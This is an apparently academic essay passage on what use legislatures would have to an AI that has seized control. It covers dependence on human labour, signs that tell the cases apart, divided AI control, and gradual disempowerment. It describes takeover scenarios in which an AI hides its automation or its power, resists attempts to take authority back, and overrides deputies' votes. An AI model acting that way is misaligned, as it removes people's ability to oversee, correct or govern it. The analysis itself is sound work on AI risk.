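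Lenders also have reason to care whether a legislature has approved a government's borrowing. In 2019 and 2020 Mozambique's Constitutional Council annulled state guarantees for about $2 billion of loans because parliament had never approved them. Legal continuity might stay useful even after machines had replaced the judges and bankers. If developers had designed those machines to follow enacted law, passing a statute might be easier for the controller than retraining them all.

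### Three degrees of dependence

A legislature's use to an AI controller would depend on whether the controller still needed people to work, needed them only to stay quiet, or needed neither.

Suppose first that the controller runs the ministries and the army but depends on people to build power stations and repair data centres. These workers could seriously harm it by stopping work, so they are in roughly the position of the merchants whom medieval kings had to consult about taxes. The controller could use a legislature to negotiate with them, and electricians might have more influence there than generals. We would expect the legislature to make real changes to bills on wages, safety and energy, and the controller to make concessions after strikes. But the controller might prefer to negotiate with each trade separately, because an assembly would also help the trades to strike together.

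Even if machines did all the work, people could still cause trouble by cutting cables or asking a foreign government for help. The controller would therefore have reason to keep them quiet, but little reason to give anyone a veto. It could pay everyone an income, a pure spoils transfer much like the public jobs that Gulf monarchies provide. Deputies could pass on local complaints, obtain favours for their constituents and debate subjects that did not threaten the controller's power. The legislature might appear to work well, with contested elections and lively debates. To see its limits, an observer would have to notice what it never discussed, such as who controls the computers and the power supply.

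A controller that did not need people to work or stay quiet would have no use for a legislature under any of the four theories, unless it wanted to hide its power. It might still keep an existing one, since even human rulers with weak allies have mostly kept theirs, and a few hundred deputies would cost very little in an automated economy. The legislature could go on meeting for years without affecting anything. People would probably have more urgent worries by then, because the controller would also have no practical reason to keep them fed and housed.

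The table lists signs that might help an outsider tell these cases apart.

| Sign | Needs human work | Needs only human quiet | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose objections change bills | Workers whom machines can't replace | Groups that could cause unrest, mostly on minor subjects | Nobody's |
| Response to a long strike | Negotiation | Little, unless unrest spreads | None |
| Public spending | Training and health care for useful workers | Enough to prevent unrest | Whatever the controller happens to value |
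| Fate of the legislature | Survives with some influence | Survives with very little | Continues as a formality or closes |

None of these signs is conclusive, because a controller could make unnecessary concessions to seem weaker than it is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation has become, how large a part AI plays in making policy, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. These measures would be useful, but complex legislation doesn't show whether a legislature is using AI or has lost control to it.

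*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better criterion: people who delegate decisions to AI are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic means of changing the objectives and rules under which it operates. If a legislature lets an AI system set tax rates but can take the job back, it has only delegated it. The most informative test would therefore be to try to take back something important. It would also be the riskiest, since a hidden controller might have to reveal itself to stop the attempt.

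A controller might also move from one degree of dependence to the next as its machines improve. People who negotiate with it while it still needs their work should expect the deal to lapse once it doesn't. If they foresee this, they have a reason to go on strike early, or to demand something the controller can't easily take back, such as physical control of the power stations. The controller, in turn, has a reason to hide how fast it is automating. Workers would therefore value an assembly that could inspect its investment plans, for much the same reason that the ruler's allies in Boix and Svolik's model value access to the accounts. The assembly would be useful to them only while a strike could still hurt the controller.

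### Divided control, slow change and the controller's values

Several AI systems might share control. Davidson sketches a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs, each developing its own systems. If no system could govern alone, some would need the others' support, and they might want a way to check that all of them were keeping to the agreement. That check would not necessarily involve humans, and systems that could exchange their records directly would have even less use for 500 deputies than a dozen generals would. A human chamber might help if the systems distrusted each other's records and were willing to let people settle their disputes.

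Developers who could still retrain the controller or switch it off would be in a stronger position than deputies. They could punish it, as Stalin's army could in principle have punished him, so it would have to consider their wishes. But a body in which developers bargained with the controller would resemble Argentina's commission of nine officers more than a parliament. It would protect the public only if the developers wanted it to, or if a legislature could still give the developers orders.

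The change might also be slow enough for existing legislatures to respond. Davidson argues that, unlike a coup, a gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Position* recommends that legislatures start taxing AI now, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. Norway is an encouraging example because its people have benefited from its oil money, but it was a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy before it found oil, and few dictatorships start with those advantages.

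Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without much of a fight. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the feedback loops all make matters worse. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, and thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. This is a fair criticism, but conflict wouldn't necessarily strengthen legislatures. A government that feared mass unrest over AI might automate its police sooner.

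*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies to people who count on the state to step in. Parts of society can correct one another, but AI makes them all less dependent on humans at the same time. If people lose their economic influence and rely on the legislature to protect them, the legislature has more to do just as governments have less reason to listen to it. The argument seems especially strong for dictatorships, where voters already couldn't remove the government.

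The British monarchy shows how little formal authority can mean. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has no say in how much people pay or where the money goes. The monarchy's decline fits Jedlička's expectation of open conflict at least as well as it fits a gradual and unnoticed loss of control. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled abroad when his support collapsed in 1688.

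A controller might also keep a legislature because it valued human self-government, perhaps as a result of how its developers trained it. The four theories don't cover this, since they explain legislatures by what the ruler gains from them. The chamber could then have real influence even if nobody could force the controller to obey it. Meng and colleagues wouldn't call this power-sharing, because people couldn't enforce the arrangement. The controller's commitment could still be credible if it valued self-government so much that it would rather give way to the chamber than override it.

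People would need a reason to believe the controller did care. Developers can test an AI system's behaviour and examine its internal workings, which nobody can do to a dictator. But a controller that merely wanted to seem respectful would also behave well in tests, and methods for reading a system's real aims are still unreliable.

Even sincere respect for self-government could conflict with concern for people's welfare. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Suppose the deputies voted for a war that the controller expected to kill millions. If it overruled them, the legislature would be only an advisory body on the most important questions. If it always gave way, even in cases like this, the deputies would have the final say and the AI system would not really be a controller.
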